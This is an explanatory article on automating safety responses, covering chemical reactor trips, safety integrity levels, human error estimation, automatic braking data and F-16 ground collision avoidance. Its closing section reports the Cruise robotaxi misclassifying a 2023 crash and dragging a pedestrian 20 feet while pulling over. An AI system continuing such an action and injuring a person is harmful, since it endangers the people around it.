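# Automating safety responses in AI-supervised systems: reliability gains and common-mode failure

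## What an automated safety response is and how it can fail

An automated safety response is an action a machine takes to prevent or limit harm when it detects a dangerous condition, without waiting for a person. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives examples such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, automatic train stops, emergency stops on machinery, and anti-lock brakes and airbags in cars. Engineers automate these responses mostly because people are slow under pressure and miss things. But one shared fault can disable every copy of an automated protection at once, and the people nearby may not understand what the machine did or whether they should stop it.

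Nearly all field experience with automated safety responses comes from conventional automation, in which sensors and short programs compare a reading with a limit. AI supervisors, which are learned models or AI agents that monitor a system and trigger, choose or withhold safety responses, are much newer. Most claims about how they will behave are therefore inferred from older machinery, and some may turn out wrong.

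### From alarm to automatic trip

A safety response has four steps: detect the dangerous condition, decide that it calls for action, act on the equipment, and confirm that the action worked. People and machines can divide these steps between them in almost any way.

Suppose a chemical reactor needs constant cooling. If the cooling fails, the contents heat up, and an operator or an automatic system has ten minutes to open a quench valve, which lets in cold liquid and stops the reaction. In the mostly manual version, a temperature alarm sounds in the control room. An operator looks at the trends, concludes that the cooling has failed, presses the button to open the valve and watches whether the temperature falls. In the fully automatic version, a sensor sends the temperature to a controller, which opens the valve if the temperature passes a fixed limit, and a switch on the valve signals that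 it has moved. Engineers call this automatic action a trip.

The process industry calls the equipment that carries out a trip a safety instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides it into input elements such as sensors and pushbuttons, a logic solver (the controller that applies the rule) and final elements such as valves and circuit breakers. These detect, decide and act, respectively. Confirmation depends on feedback to the operators' screens. One system usually performs several safety functions, each with its own trigger and action.

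Real plants combine human and automatic responses. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank. Pressure above a "high" threshold triggers an alarm, and at a higher threshold, "high high", the logic solver closes a shutdown valve regardless of what the operator is doing. A person can start an emergency shutdown of a whole site from a screen or a pushbutton, and a confirmed gas leak or fire can start one automatically. The same valves and breakers operate in either case. Automating a response therefore usually means automating the decision, since machines have long done the detecting and most of the acting.

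The decision can involve several steps. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes how operators in a chemical plant must interpret the alarms, work out the likely cause, weigh the available fixes and act before a protective trip shuts the plant down. A fixed trip only compares a measured value with a limit.

### Where a learned model can sit

Learned models can enter this chain in three arrangements with very different risks, so a designer needs to know which one is under consideration.

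The most modest is a learned detector that triggers a fixed action. On the reactor, a model trained on past readings might recognise from the combination of flow, pump vibration and temperature that cooling is failing, before any one of them crosses a limit. It would then open the quench valve, the only action available to it. Cars already work this way when a camera model recognises a pedestrian and the car brakes. Chemical plants are further behind. A basic obstacle is that a well-run plant produces few failures for a detector to learn from. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a feasibility study on a single process, ethylene oxidation, reports that real failure data are hard to obtain and often sparse even where they exist.

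An AI supervisor that chooses the action has much more discretion. On the reactor, it could start a standby pump, cut the feed, open the quench valve or do nothing. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a similar arrangement in simulation, where language-model agents diagnosed faults and issued operator commands in twenty scenarios involving a reactor and a distillation column. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Agents using three of the four language models reduced that to between 5 and 8 when their proposals had to pass a check before execution. The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules screened its proposals, and 15 when a language model screened them.

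Those results come from a hypothetical plant and small models, well short of the strongest available in 2026. The layout matters as much as the numbers, because the agents worked above 11 independent safety functions in fixed logic that they were not permitted to bypass. The agents tried to make trips unnecessary and never replaced one. In four scenarios, all losses of condenser cooling, a separate analysis found no single action that would have kept the plant running. Driverless cars, which have to choose between braking, swerving and pulling over, are probably the closest everyday equivalent, though it's hard to tell from outside how much of that choice a learned model makes.

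The remaining arrangement leaves fixed protection in place and has an AI supervisor monitor it. The supervisor might detect that the readings of two thermometers have drifted apart, that the quench valve moves more slowly than last year, or that a maintenance crew has left a bypass on, which disables the protection before it is needed. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, suggest a modest version in which AI assistants help analyse and classify failures of protective equipment and search for root causes. In that role the model works offline, and an engineer can check its output before anyone acts on it.

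A live version needs much more care over what the supervisor may do, because a supervisor that can hold back trips it classes as false can leave the reactor with no protection at all when it is wrong. If it can only raise an alarm or add a trip, its mistakes mostly cause false alarms and unnecessary shutdowns.

### Why most protection is still fixed logic

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes possible uses for learned models at every level of a plant, from small pre-trained models in local controllers to maintenance forecasts for a whole site. But most protection in service still uses fixed logic. The evidence for this is indirect and comes largely from the standards.

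The central one is IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, on which many industries base their own. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, reads the current edition, from 2010, as not permitting AI. She argues that training data replace an explicit specification, which leaves little to check the system against, and that nobody can review a trained model the way a programmer reviews code. The standard also restricts designers to functions simple enough to verify fully, and a safety function has to behave as specified every time, which is hard to guarantee if a model's training data were incomplete or its performance has declined. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, reads the standard less strictly, as advising against AI for all but the least demanding grade of safety function, where it is neutral.

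Engineers had a similar argument when programmable controllers began to replace the electromechanical relays that had provided the logic in these systems until the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, many safety specialists objected that software was less transparent, could hide faults for long periods and was too easy to change. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of the effort to use such controllers safely. That history gives some reason to expect that learned models will come to be used too, but the parallel is imperfect because an engineer can't read a neural network line by line as they can a controller's program.

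Safety standards are starting to address AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, covers both AI inside a safety function and fixed safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, the layout Vyas and Mercangöz used. According to Lundteigen, the report is being turned into a formal standard. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment that would add guidance on machine learning to the European standard for railway software. Myklebust and colleagues still foresee AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases", and they describe the kind of safeguard it would need. A separate component compares the model's outputs with a known safe range. If the outputs leave that range, the component switches to a simple backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

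### Failing to act, and acting for nothing

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* sorts the failures of a safety system into two types. Either the system does not perform on a demand, which is an occasion when the safety response is actually needed, or it performs without a demand.

A failure on demand occurs when the response is needed but doesn't happen, as when the reactor loses its cooling and the quench valve stays shut. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the response fails when it is needed. A spurious trip occurs when the response fires without any danger, as when a broken thermometer reads too hot and cold liquid floods a normal batch.

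Failures on demand are hard to manage because the fault is often present long before the demand. A quench valve may sit idle for years, and from the control room a stuck valve looks the same as a working one. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* therefore distinguishes detected failures, which online diagnostics reveal, from undetected failures, which only a functional test or a real demand reveals.

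IEC 61508 also distinguishes dangerous failures from safe ones, and it counts faults that merely cause spurious trips as safe. A response tries to reach a safe state, a condition in which the risk of harm is low enough. That condition depends on the equipment. Lundteigen's examples include an oil and gas facility that shuts down, a nuclear plant that has to keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft that has to keep flying to an airport. For an airbag the safe state is "released", yet an airbag that goes off while the car is moving normally can make the driver lose control, so calling spurious trips safe can mislead.

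Designers can trade one error for the other. A fail-safe device goes to its safe state by itself when something foreseeable breaks. For example, a shutdown valve may have a spring that closes it when the power fails. Loss of power then can't keep the valve from closing when it is needed, but an ordinary power fault also stops the plant.

Reliability is usually graded by safety integrity level (SIL), which measures how likely a safety function is to fail when it is needed. For a function needed no more than about once a year, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which covers probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Concepts and Requirements* that a SIL 2 function must fail less than once in every 100 demands or tests. A SIL applies to one safety function, not the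 whole system. It also determines how much rigour is required in hardware, software and procedures, because a probability calculation doesn't capture every kind of failure. A higher level doesn't guarantee more safety overall. Lundteigen points out that a SIL 4 system may be more prone to stopping production, which can have bad side effects.

### Faults that defeat several protections, and behaviour that nobody can read

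The standard way to make failure on demand rarer is to install more than one channel, each a complete path from sensor through decision to action. A voting rule combines their outputs. Under 1-out-of-2 voting, the system acts if either channel signals a need to act, and under 2-out-of-3 voting, it acts if at least two do. Redundancy makes failure on demand much rarer when the channels fail independently.

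In a common-mode failure, several channels fail together from one shared cause (nuclear regulators now call this common-cause failure). For example, a technician calibrates all three of a reactor's thermometers against the same faulty reference, so all three read too low when the cooling stops. Learned detectors could also share a cause of failure, such as gaps in the same training data. The usual countermeasure is diversity, which means building the channels differently so they are less likely to share faults.

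A single point of failure is a component or resource whose loss alone defeats the response. Lundteigen warns that if a plant ran its process shutdown, its emergency shutdown and its fire and gas protection on one logic solver, the failure of that solver could disable all three. The idea overlaps with common-mode failure, but the two require different searches, because a drawing of the system shows a shared logic solver but not a shared calibration mistake.

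Opaque behaviour means that the people responsible can't tell why the automation acted or predict what it will do next. For example, the quench valve might open while every reading on the operator's screen looks normal and the only explanation is a model's danger score of 0.93. The quench may well have been right, but the operator has no good basis for an override, which is a person's decision to stop, reverse or replace an automated action. Engineers face a related problem long before any alarm, because nobody can inspect the internals of a large neural network to find the errors and gaps in what it has learned, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out.

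### The reactor in numbers

Arguments about all this go better with figures attached, so the reactor gets some. They are illustrative and describe no real plant.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| The reactor loses its cooling (the demand) | 0.2 times a year |
| Time available to open the quench valve | 10 minutes |
| The operator fails to open it in time | 1 case in 10 |
| An automatic channel fails to open it | 1 case in 100 |
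| An automatic channel trips spuriously | 0.1 times a year |
| A spurious quench causes harm | 1 case in 200 |

The operator's 1 in 10 covers every way of being too late, from missing the alarm to spending the ten minutes on the wrong diagnosis. The automatic channel is respectable but ordinary equipment, since a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100 puts it in SIL 1, at the border with SIL 2. A spurious quench might harm someone nearby if the sudden cold cracks a fitting and hot liquid reaches them. At a real plant, the figures would come from a hazard analysis and from records of failures and tests. The 1 in 200 would probably be the hardest to defend, since few sites can have had enough spurious quenches to count the injuries.

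## Deciding when a machine should respond instead of a person

The first argument for automating a response is usually that a person may not have enough time to act. The operator of the example reactor has ten minutes to open the quench valve, which is less time than it seems, given everything that has to happen before the deadline.

### Adding up the time

The process industry calls the time between a failure and the harm it would cause, if nothing intervened, the process safety time. A person has only part of that time to notice, diagnose, decide and act, because the temperature must first rise far enough to set off an alarm, and later the valve must open and the cold liquid must take effect. The reactor's ten minutes already exclude the time the liquid needs. A budget for those ten minutes might look like this, with invented but plausible times.

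| Step | Typical operator (minutes) | Slow operator (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails, alarm sounds | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Notice the alarm | 0.5 | 2 |
| Diagnose the cause | 3 | 7 |
| Decide to quench | 0.5 | 1 |
| Press the button, valve opens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

The typical operator finishes with four minutes to spare, but the slow one finishes two minutes too late, so comparing the time available with an average response isn't enough. The designer needs to know how often the response takes longer than the time available, which depends on how much response times vary. Diagnosis time varies the most here, because an operator who settles on the wrong cause may not find the right one in time. An operator can also respond well within ten minutes and still be wrong. The National Academies note that a human controller may lose track of the situation, miss signs of a threat and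 take the wrong action.

An automatic channel needs perhaps a second to read the sensor and apply its rule, plus the same half minute for the valve. Even if its trip limit is well above the alarm limit, it has minutes to spare.

Better alarms can also close a gap in the time budget, without automating the response. An alarm on coolant flow would sound as soon as the pump stopped, giving the operator back most of the first 1.5 minutes. A more specific alarm ("cooling lost" instead of "temperature high") would shorten the diagnosis. A learned detector that recognises the failure early could do both while leaving the decision to a person, provided operators believe its warnings.

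At 62 mph, a car covers about 28 metres a second. An alert driver takes about a second and a half to see a hazard and reach the brake, and the car travels roughly 40 metres in that time. A driver who is looking at a phone hasn't begun to react by then.

### Putting a number on human error

A human error probability is the number of times people get a task wrong divided by the number of times they attempt it. Nuclear engineers developed most of the methods for estimating these probabilities because they needed them for their risk assessments.

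The best known is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst breaks a task into steps, such as reading a gauge or selecting a switch, and looks up each step's basic error probability in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience, and combines them along a tree of possible successes and failures.

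THERP also corrects for dependence between people's errors. Suppose each of two operators would miss the right diagnosis 1 time in 10. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 1 time in 100. But the second operator has heard the first one's theory and is looking at the same screens. For high dependence, THERP replaces the second person's error probability N with (1 + N)/2, which is 0.55 here. The pair then fails 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 of the time, which is about half as often as one operator alone but more than five times as often as two independent operators.

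Breaking a task into small steps doesn't work well for diagnosis under time pressure, so analysts use time-reliability curves, which show the chance that nobody has responded correctly by a given time after the signal. THERP's curve for a control-room crew facing a single abnormal event puts the chance of a failed diagnosis at 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30.

Another curve, the Human Cognitive Reliability correlation of 1984, scales the time to the difficulty of the task. If m is the median response time and t the time available, then for work that follows a written rule

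P(no response by time t) = exp(−[(t/m − 0.6) / 0.601]^0.9)

In the reactor budget, the alarm and the final action take 2 of the 10 minutes, so t is 8. A typical operator takes 4 minutes to notice, diagnose and decide, so m is 4 and the formula gives 0.12, close to the 1 in 10 assumed for the reactor. If a confusing display raises the median to 6 minutes, the result rises to 0.30. With the original 4-minute median, the method's constants for practised routines give 0.02, and its constants for problems that operators must reason out from scratch give 0.19. An analyst's choice of category can therefore change the answer by a factor of about ten.

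The NRC's newer family of methods, IDHEAS (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System), separates running out of time from getting it wrong. It covers failures to detect, understand, decide, act and coordinate between teams, and lets the analyst adjust each for factors such as poor information or distraction. The total is

P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

where Pt is the chance that the response takes longer than the time available and Pc is the chance that people fail even though they have enough time. If the reactor's operator runs out of time on 1 occasion in 20 and makes a fatal misjudgement on another 1 in 20, the total is 0.0975, again about 1 in 10. The separation is useful to a designer because the remedies differ. An earlier alarm reduces Pt and may do nothing for Pc.

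All these methods look more precise than they are. Real emergencies are rare, and plants seldom record how often operators handled one correctly, so the total needed to calculate an error rate is missing. Many of the values in THERP's tables rest on Swain and Guttmann's judgement, as they openly acknowledged. They put an uncertainty factor of ten on the ten-minute diagnosis figure, which gives a range from 1 in 100 to certain failure. Simulators supply more data, but a crew in a simulator knows something is about to go wrong. In an international comparison on the Halden research simulator in Norway, analysts predicted how real crews would perform, and their estimates for the same action sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

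Data on human error are slowly improving. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) describes HuREX, a framework that collects records from nuclear simulators and real events and uses statistical regression to estimate error probabilities from them. Analysts have far less data on operators who supervise AI systems, and applying a nuclear figure to those operators is mostly guesswork.

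### How much credit an operator gets

Since the numbers are so soft, industries have adopted blunt rules about how much a designer may rely on a person.

Process plants commonly use layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent layer of protection, then compares the result with a target. An operator who answers an alarm can count as one layer. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, limits the ordinary control system to a tenfold risk reduction per layer, and most operator alarms run through that system. For those alarms, the analyst can assume a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10 for the operator's response, however good the crew. If the analyst claims a larger risk reduction, the alarm equipment must meet the full requirements for safety systems.

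Even the tenfold credit applies only if the alarm doesn't depend on the sensor or controller whose failure started the trouble, and the operator has a written procedure, training in it and enough time to act. The 2001 LOPA guidebook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, suggests a 1 in 10 probability of failure for a simple, well-documented action with ten minutes to take it. That is the lowest probability in the range it gives, which runs up to certain failure.

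The example reactor narrowly misses that standard. Its alarm sounds 1.5 minutes after the cooling fails, which leaves the operator 8.5 minutes. A strict assessor would give no credit for the operator and would count every loss of cooling as a harmful event, or 0.2 harmful events a year, until the designer moved the alarm or added a trip.

Nuclear regulators have relied more on fixed times. Germany's 30-minute rule requires automatic systems to control an accident for the first half hour without help from operators. European utilities have asked for the same 30 minutes in new designs, and an hour for actions outside the control room. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 calculates a minimum time by adding allowances for diagnosis and for carrying out the action, with more diagnosis time for rarer and more severe events. If harm could occur before that minimum time has passed, the designer has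 to automate the response.

The NRC has moved towards using demonstrations to assess manual actions that back up digital protection systems. The applicant estimates how long the action takes, shows that this leaves a margin within the time available, and then has real crews perform it in a simulator. This is better evidence than a fixed number of minutes because it tests the actual displays and procedures, but it costs a lot more and still can't reproduce the surprise of a real event.

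The reactor's ten minutes fall short of the 30-minute rule. Both traditions would lead its designer towards an automatic quench, although neither includes a calculation showing that operators do badly at this particular task.

### The operator against the machine

With the assumed figures, including 0.2 losses of cooling a year, the comparison takes two lines.

- Operator alone: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 harmful events a year, or one in 50 years.
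- One automatic channel: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 harmful events a year, or one in 500 years.

The machine is ten times better, before counting spurious trips. Whether one event in 500 years is good enough depends on what the people exposed to the risk and their regulator will tolerate.

The tenfold advantage is uncertain because THERP's uncertainty factor allows the operator's true failure probability to be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1. The operator-only figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2 events a year, and at the low end the operator does as well as the machine. The machine's figure has errors too, but engineers can reduce them by opening the quench valve on a schedule and counting how often it sticks. Nobody can stage a few hundred genuine cooling failures to see how operators respond.

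On THERP's curve, a crew with 20 minutes for diagnosis fails 1 time in 100, the same as the automatic channel, and a crew with 30 minutes fails 1 time in 1,000. LOPA practice would not accept either number for an ordinary alarm. The LOPA limit is probably the better guide for a chemical plant with one operator on shift, because THERP's nuclear curve assumes a trained crew and a strong signal. Even so, an automatic channel's advantage shrinks as the time available grows, and a slow hazard may not justify one.

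### What automatic braking has achieved

The reactor example uses assumed numbers, but data on automatic emergency braking come from millions of cars. Sensors detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and the car brakes if the driver hasn't.

In an early American study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, found that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by about 40%, while a collision warning that left braking to the driver cut them by 23% (CollisionWeek, 2016). According to Automotive Fleet, the study used police reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014 and looked at models that offered the technology as an option. This keeps the cars similar but weakens the comparison, because drivers who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful than those who don't.

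The largest recent evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and vice versa. The carmakers have a stake in the results, but a non-profit company, MITRE, does the analysis. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars with automatic braking. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) used the same data to examine injuries.

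| Front-to-rear crashes, by worst injury | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

PARTS had no record of how far each car had driven, so it used the number of times cars were struck from behind as a proxy for time spent in traffic. A car's own automatic braking should have little effect on that number. PARTS then compared it with the number of times cars struck the vehicle in front. If cars without automatic braking struck the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, and cars with it did so 51 times, the reduction would be 49%. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit.

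The method may overstate the benefit of automatic braking, because a car that brakes hard or for no reason may be more likely to be hit from behind, which would inflate the control count. The effect on the estimate would probably be small. If automatic braking made cars 5% more likely to be struck, the true reduction would be about 47%. PARTS also cites earlier comparisons with actual mileage that support the method.

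Two gaps in the data matter more for judging what automatic braking contributes. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the 49% reflects the combined effect of both. The PARTS data showed only whether the factory had installed the system, not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash. If many drivers had turned it off, the system would be more effective when switched on than the study found.

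IIHS reached a similar figure without using control crashes. Its *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped* (2022) describes a study of police-reported crashes in 25 states, which FI Magazine says found a 43% lower rear-end crash rate per registered vehicle year. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports that automatic braking offsets the rear-end crashes these cameras cause by making drivers stop short.

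Because the methods agree, a large effect on rear-end crashes is hard to doubt. The effect on overall harm is much smaller. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites an insurance-data study in which cars with automatic braking had 13% fewer property damage claims. This is consistent with the 49% figure, since many claims come from collisions the system was never meant to prevent. PARTS found a reduction of only 8.5% in single-vehicle frontal crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists.

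In the same study, cars that only warned of a lane departure showed no significant reduction in crashes where a single vehicle left the road. Cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer such crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. A warning only helps if the driver can respond in time, and drivers who are drifting off the road often can't.

These studies are suggestive evidence at best about AI supervisors, because PARTS grouped cars by whether they had the feature, not by whether a learned model recognised the obstacle.

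### The dispute over the American braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA required automatic braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries each year. Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold.

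On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The proposal is open to comment, although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking.

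Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. Both sides can be right on the facts, because having some form of the system is much easier than meeting the 2024 standard. *Most Auto-Braking Systems Actually Work Now, Says IIHS* (Alaniz, 2025) reports good results on the institute's track, apart from trouble with motorcycles, but a car that passes the institute's test can still fail the government's. PARTS also found a lower benefit for the most serious crashes, which is consistent with a weakness at high speed but doesn't prove one.

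An automated safety system may be well worth having before it works across the whole range of demands. Automatic braking that halves ordinary rear-end crashes is worth having even if it doesn't work perfectly at 62 mph. But a designer who removes the human response because the machine does so well on average needs the machine to work across the whole range.

### A machine that waits for the pilot

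A fighter pilot may be unable to respond to danger at all. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or concentrate on a target and fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, uses fixed logic rather than a learned model. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

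The ground-collision avoidance system's designers ranked its requirements: it must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and then prevent collisions. Low flying is part of the job, and pilots would switch off a system that interrupted it. So the automation waits until a competent pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so, and the pilot can still override it. Waiting gives up some protection, because a later recovery leaves less margin for map errors or an unexpected loss of thrust, but it keeps pilots from switching the system off.

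By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving at least ten pilots. In the best-known case, in 2016, a student over Arizona passed out in a turn and his aircraft dived at high speed. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

A count of saves has no control group, so nobody knows how many of the pilots would have pulled up a moment later without the system. The count also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Measuring the system's effect the way the braking studies do would require comparing ground collisions per flight hour for similar aircraft on similar missions, with and without the system. Such crashes are so rare that the estimate would stay imprecise for years. Some individual cases are still strong evidence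 without statistics, such as an unconscious pilot in a steep dive who was not going to recover by himself in time. The saves show convincingly that the system can work when it matters, but they provide little information about how often it does.

### Where the human error goes

Supporters of automation often quote the share of accidents caused by human error, because replacing people seems the obvious remedy if they cause most accidents. Gursel and colleagues collect such figures, including 75% in aviation, 80% in the process industries and 70 to 90% across complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants.

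The figures can't support that argument. The 70 to 90% covers accidents caused directly or indirectly by human error, and the review distinguishes active errors, which operators make on the spot, from latent errors, which can lie dormant for years in a design or management decision. An automatic trip removes some active errors but leaves the latent ones, and its designers and technicians add more.

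In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former NHTSA adviser, disputes the claim by proponents of driverless cars that drivers cause 94% of crashes. She says NHTSA, the source of the number, described the driver's error only as the last event in a chain and warned against reading it as the cause. She argues that automation moves human error from the end of the chain to the beginning, into the coding of the system, where it is latent and harder to deal with. Her examples include a driverless car that hit a sign, a self-driving lorry that hit a concrete barrier and a robotaxi that ran into the back of a bus.

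She is right that the error moves from the operator to the designer, but this can still be worthwhile. A designer has months to think about the quench valve, colleagues to check the work and a chance to test it, while the operator has eight and a half minutes. The braking studies already count some of the designers' errors, since their figures include crashes that happen when a programming mistake stops a car from braking. Even with those crashes included, the cars had about half as many rear-end crashes.

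The reactor's automatic channel can still outperform the operator when maintenance errors make it less reliable. Suppose that its 1 in 100 chance of failure covers only equipment faults, and that technicians also leave the quench valve bypassed after maintenance, so that it is out of action in another 1 in 100 cooling failures. The channel then allows about 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 harmful events a year, which is twice the earlier figure but still a fifth of the operator's.

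A coding error matters more to the owner of a thousand reactors than to the owner of one, because every site runs the same code, while a tired operator's mistake affects only one site. Operators who rarely handle the emergency by hand also lose practice, so they are less able to step in when such an error occurs. An estimate of the gain from automation needs to include a figure for design and maintenance errors, because leaving it out treats it as zero.

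### Conditions that favour automating

The strongest reason to automate is a lack of time. If even a well-trained person would often respond too late, as in a car closing on stopped traffic, the machine doesn't have to be very good to do better. With half an hour or more, a person can check other evidence and ask a colleague, so the designer should look first at better alarms. For times in between, as with the reactor, the right choice depends on error probabilities that nobody knows well, so it is reasonable to use the time rules rather than pretend to know those probabilities.

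The signal also has to be clear. A high temperature on a working thermometer and terrain directly ahead of an aircraft are fairly direct signs of danger. A learned model's score for "abnormal behaviour" is less direct, so a machine acting on it will miss more real dangers and respond to more false alarms, and its speed will only make it reach the wrong answer sooner.

Finally, one action should be right in nearly every case. Quenching a reactor that has lost its cooling ruins the batch but rarely makes the danger worse. An AI supervisor that has to choose among several actions must diagnose the problem as well as respond to it, and the gains from braking and ground avoidance don't transfer to it directly. Even braking is a good default only in some settings. Cummings describes a robotaxi that began a left turn across traffic in June 2022, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn,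 and braked to a halt in the middle of the intersection, where the oncoming car hit it.

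## Choosing the safe action and the point at which it fires

Machines that detect danger usually stop by default, but stopping was the wrong response for the robotaxi in the middle of the intersection. A human operator can decide on the spot what to do and whether the evidence justifies it, whereas whoever automates the response has to decide both in advance.

### Where stopping is safe and where it isn't

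The safe action is easy to choose for the reactor. Quenching removes the heat that makes the reactor dangerous, and the cold mixture can then sit in the vessel while people find out what went wrong. Because the reactor is safe when stopped, the designer can also make the quench valve fail-safe.

A nuclear plant still needs cooling after it shuts down because the fuel keeps producing heat, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A ventilator is a harder case because it breathes for the patient, so shutting it down after a fault creates an emergency. The machine can sound an alarm and open a valve to room air, but a patient who can't breathe unaided then depends on a nurse arriving with a hand-pumped bag.

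Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a fault, though perhaps less well. It usually costs more than fail-safe equipment because the designer has to provide something that still works, such as a second flight computer.

For a car, the safe action changes from one moment to the next, because stopping is safe on a hard shoulder but very dangerous on a level crossing. Sometimes stopping leaves the car's occupants fine but causes problems for other people. IEEE Spectrum shows a driverless Waymo car that stopped in a San Francisco street in February 2023 because a back door wasn't fully closed, and held up the traffic behind it.

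A designer can test whether one fixed action is enough by supposing that the machine stops now and nobody comes for an hour. If nobody would be worse off, a fixed action will probably do. If someone might be, the response has to depend on the situation, which the machine must assess with sensors and software that may themselves be faulty.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi operated in San Francisco by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM), got such a judgement wrong. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its subsequent dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent's analysis, annexed to the law firm's report, supports the following sequence of events.

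1. A car with a human driver hit a woman on foot. Until then, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both her and the other car.
2. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi lost track of her and struck her at 18.6 mph, a speed that Smart Cities Dive reports.
3. The robotaxi stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side-impact collision.
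4. For a side impact, the software called for a pullover to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car moved off with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reports.

Carrier Management (2024) attributes the decision to move to three errors, about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds a fourth: the software could not detect that the car was dragging her, even though her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras.

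The pullover suited the crash that the software had inferred, a scrape along the side, but it was disastrous in the crash that had happened. Koopman (2024), an expert on automated vehicles who reconstructed the crash from the two commissioned documents, treats the pullover as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stopped position that makes a further crash less likely. After a side scrape, a car that stays in a live lane blocks traffic and may cause another collision.

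The woman survived with severe injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged her. Cruise halted its operations. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The failure to disclose the dragging probably damaged the company at least as much as the car's misclassification of the crash.

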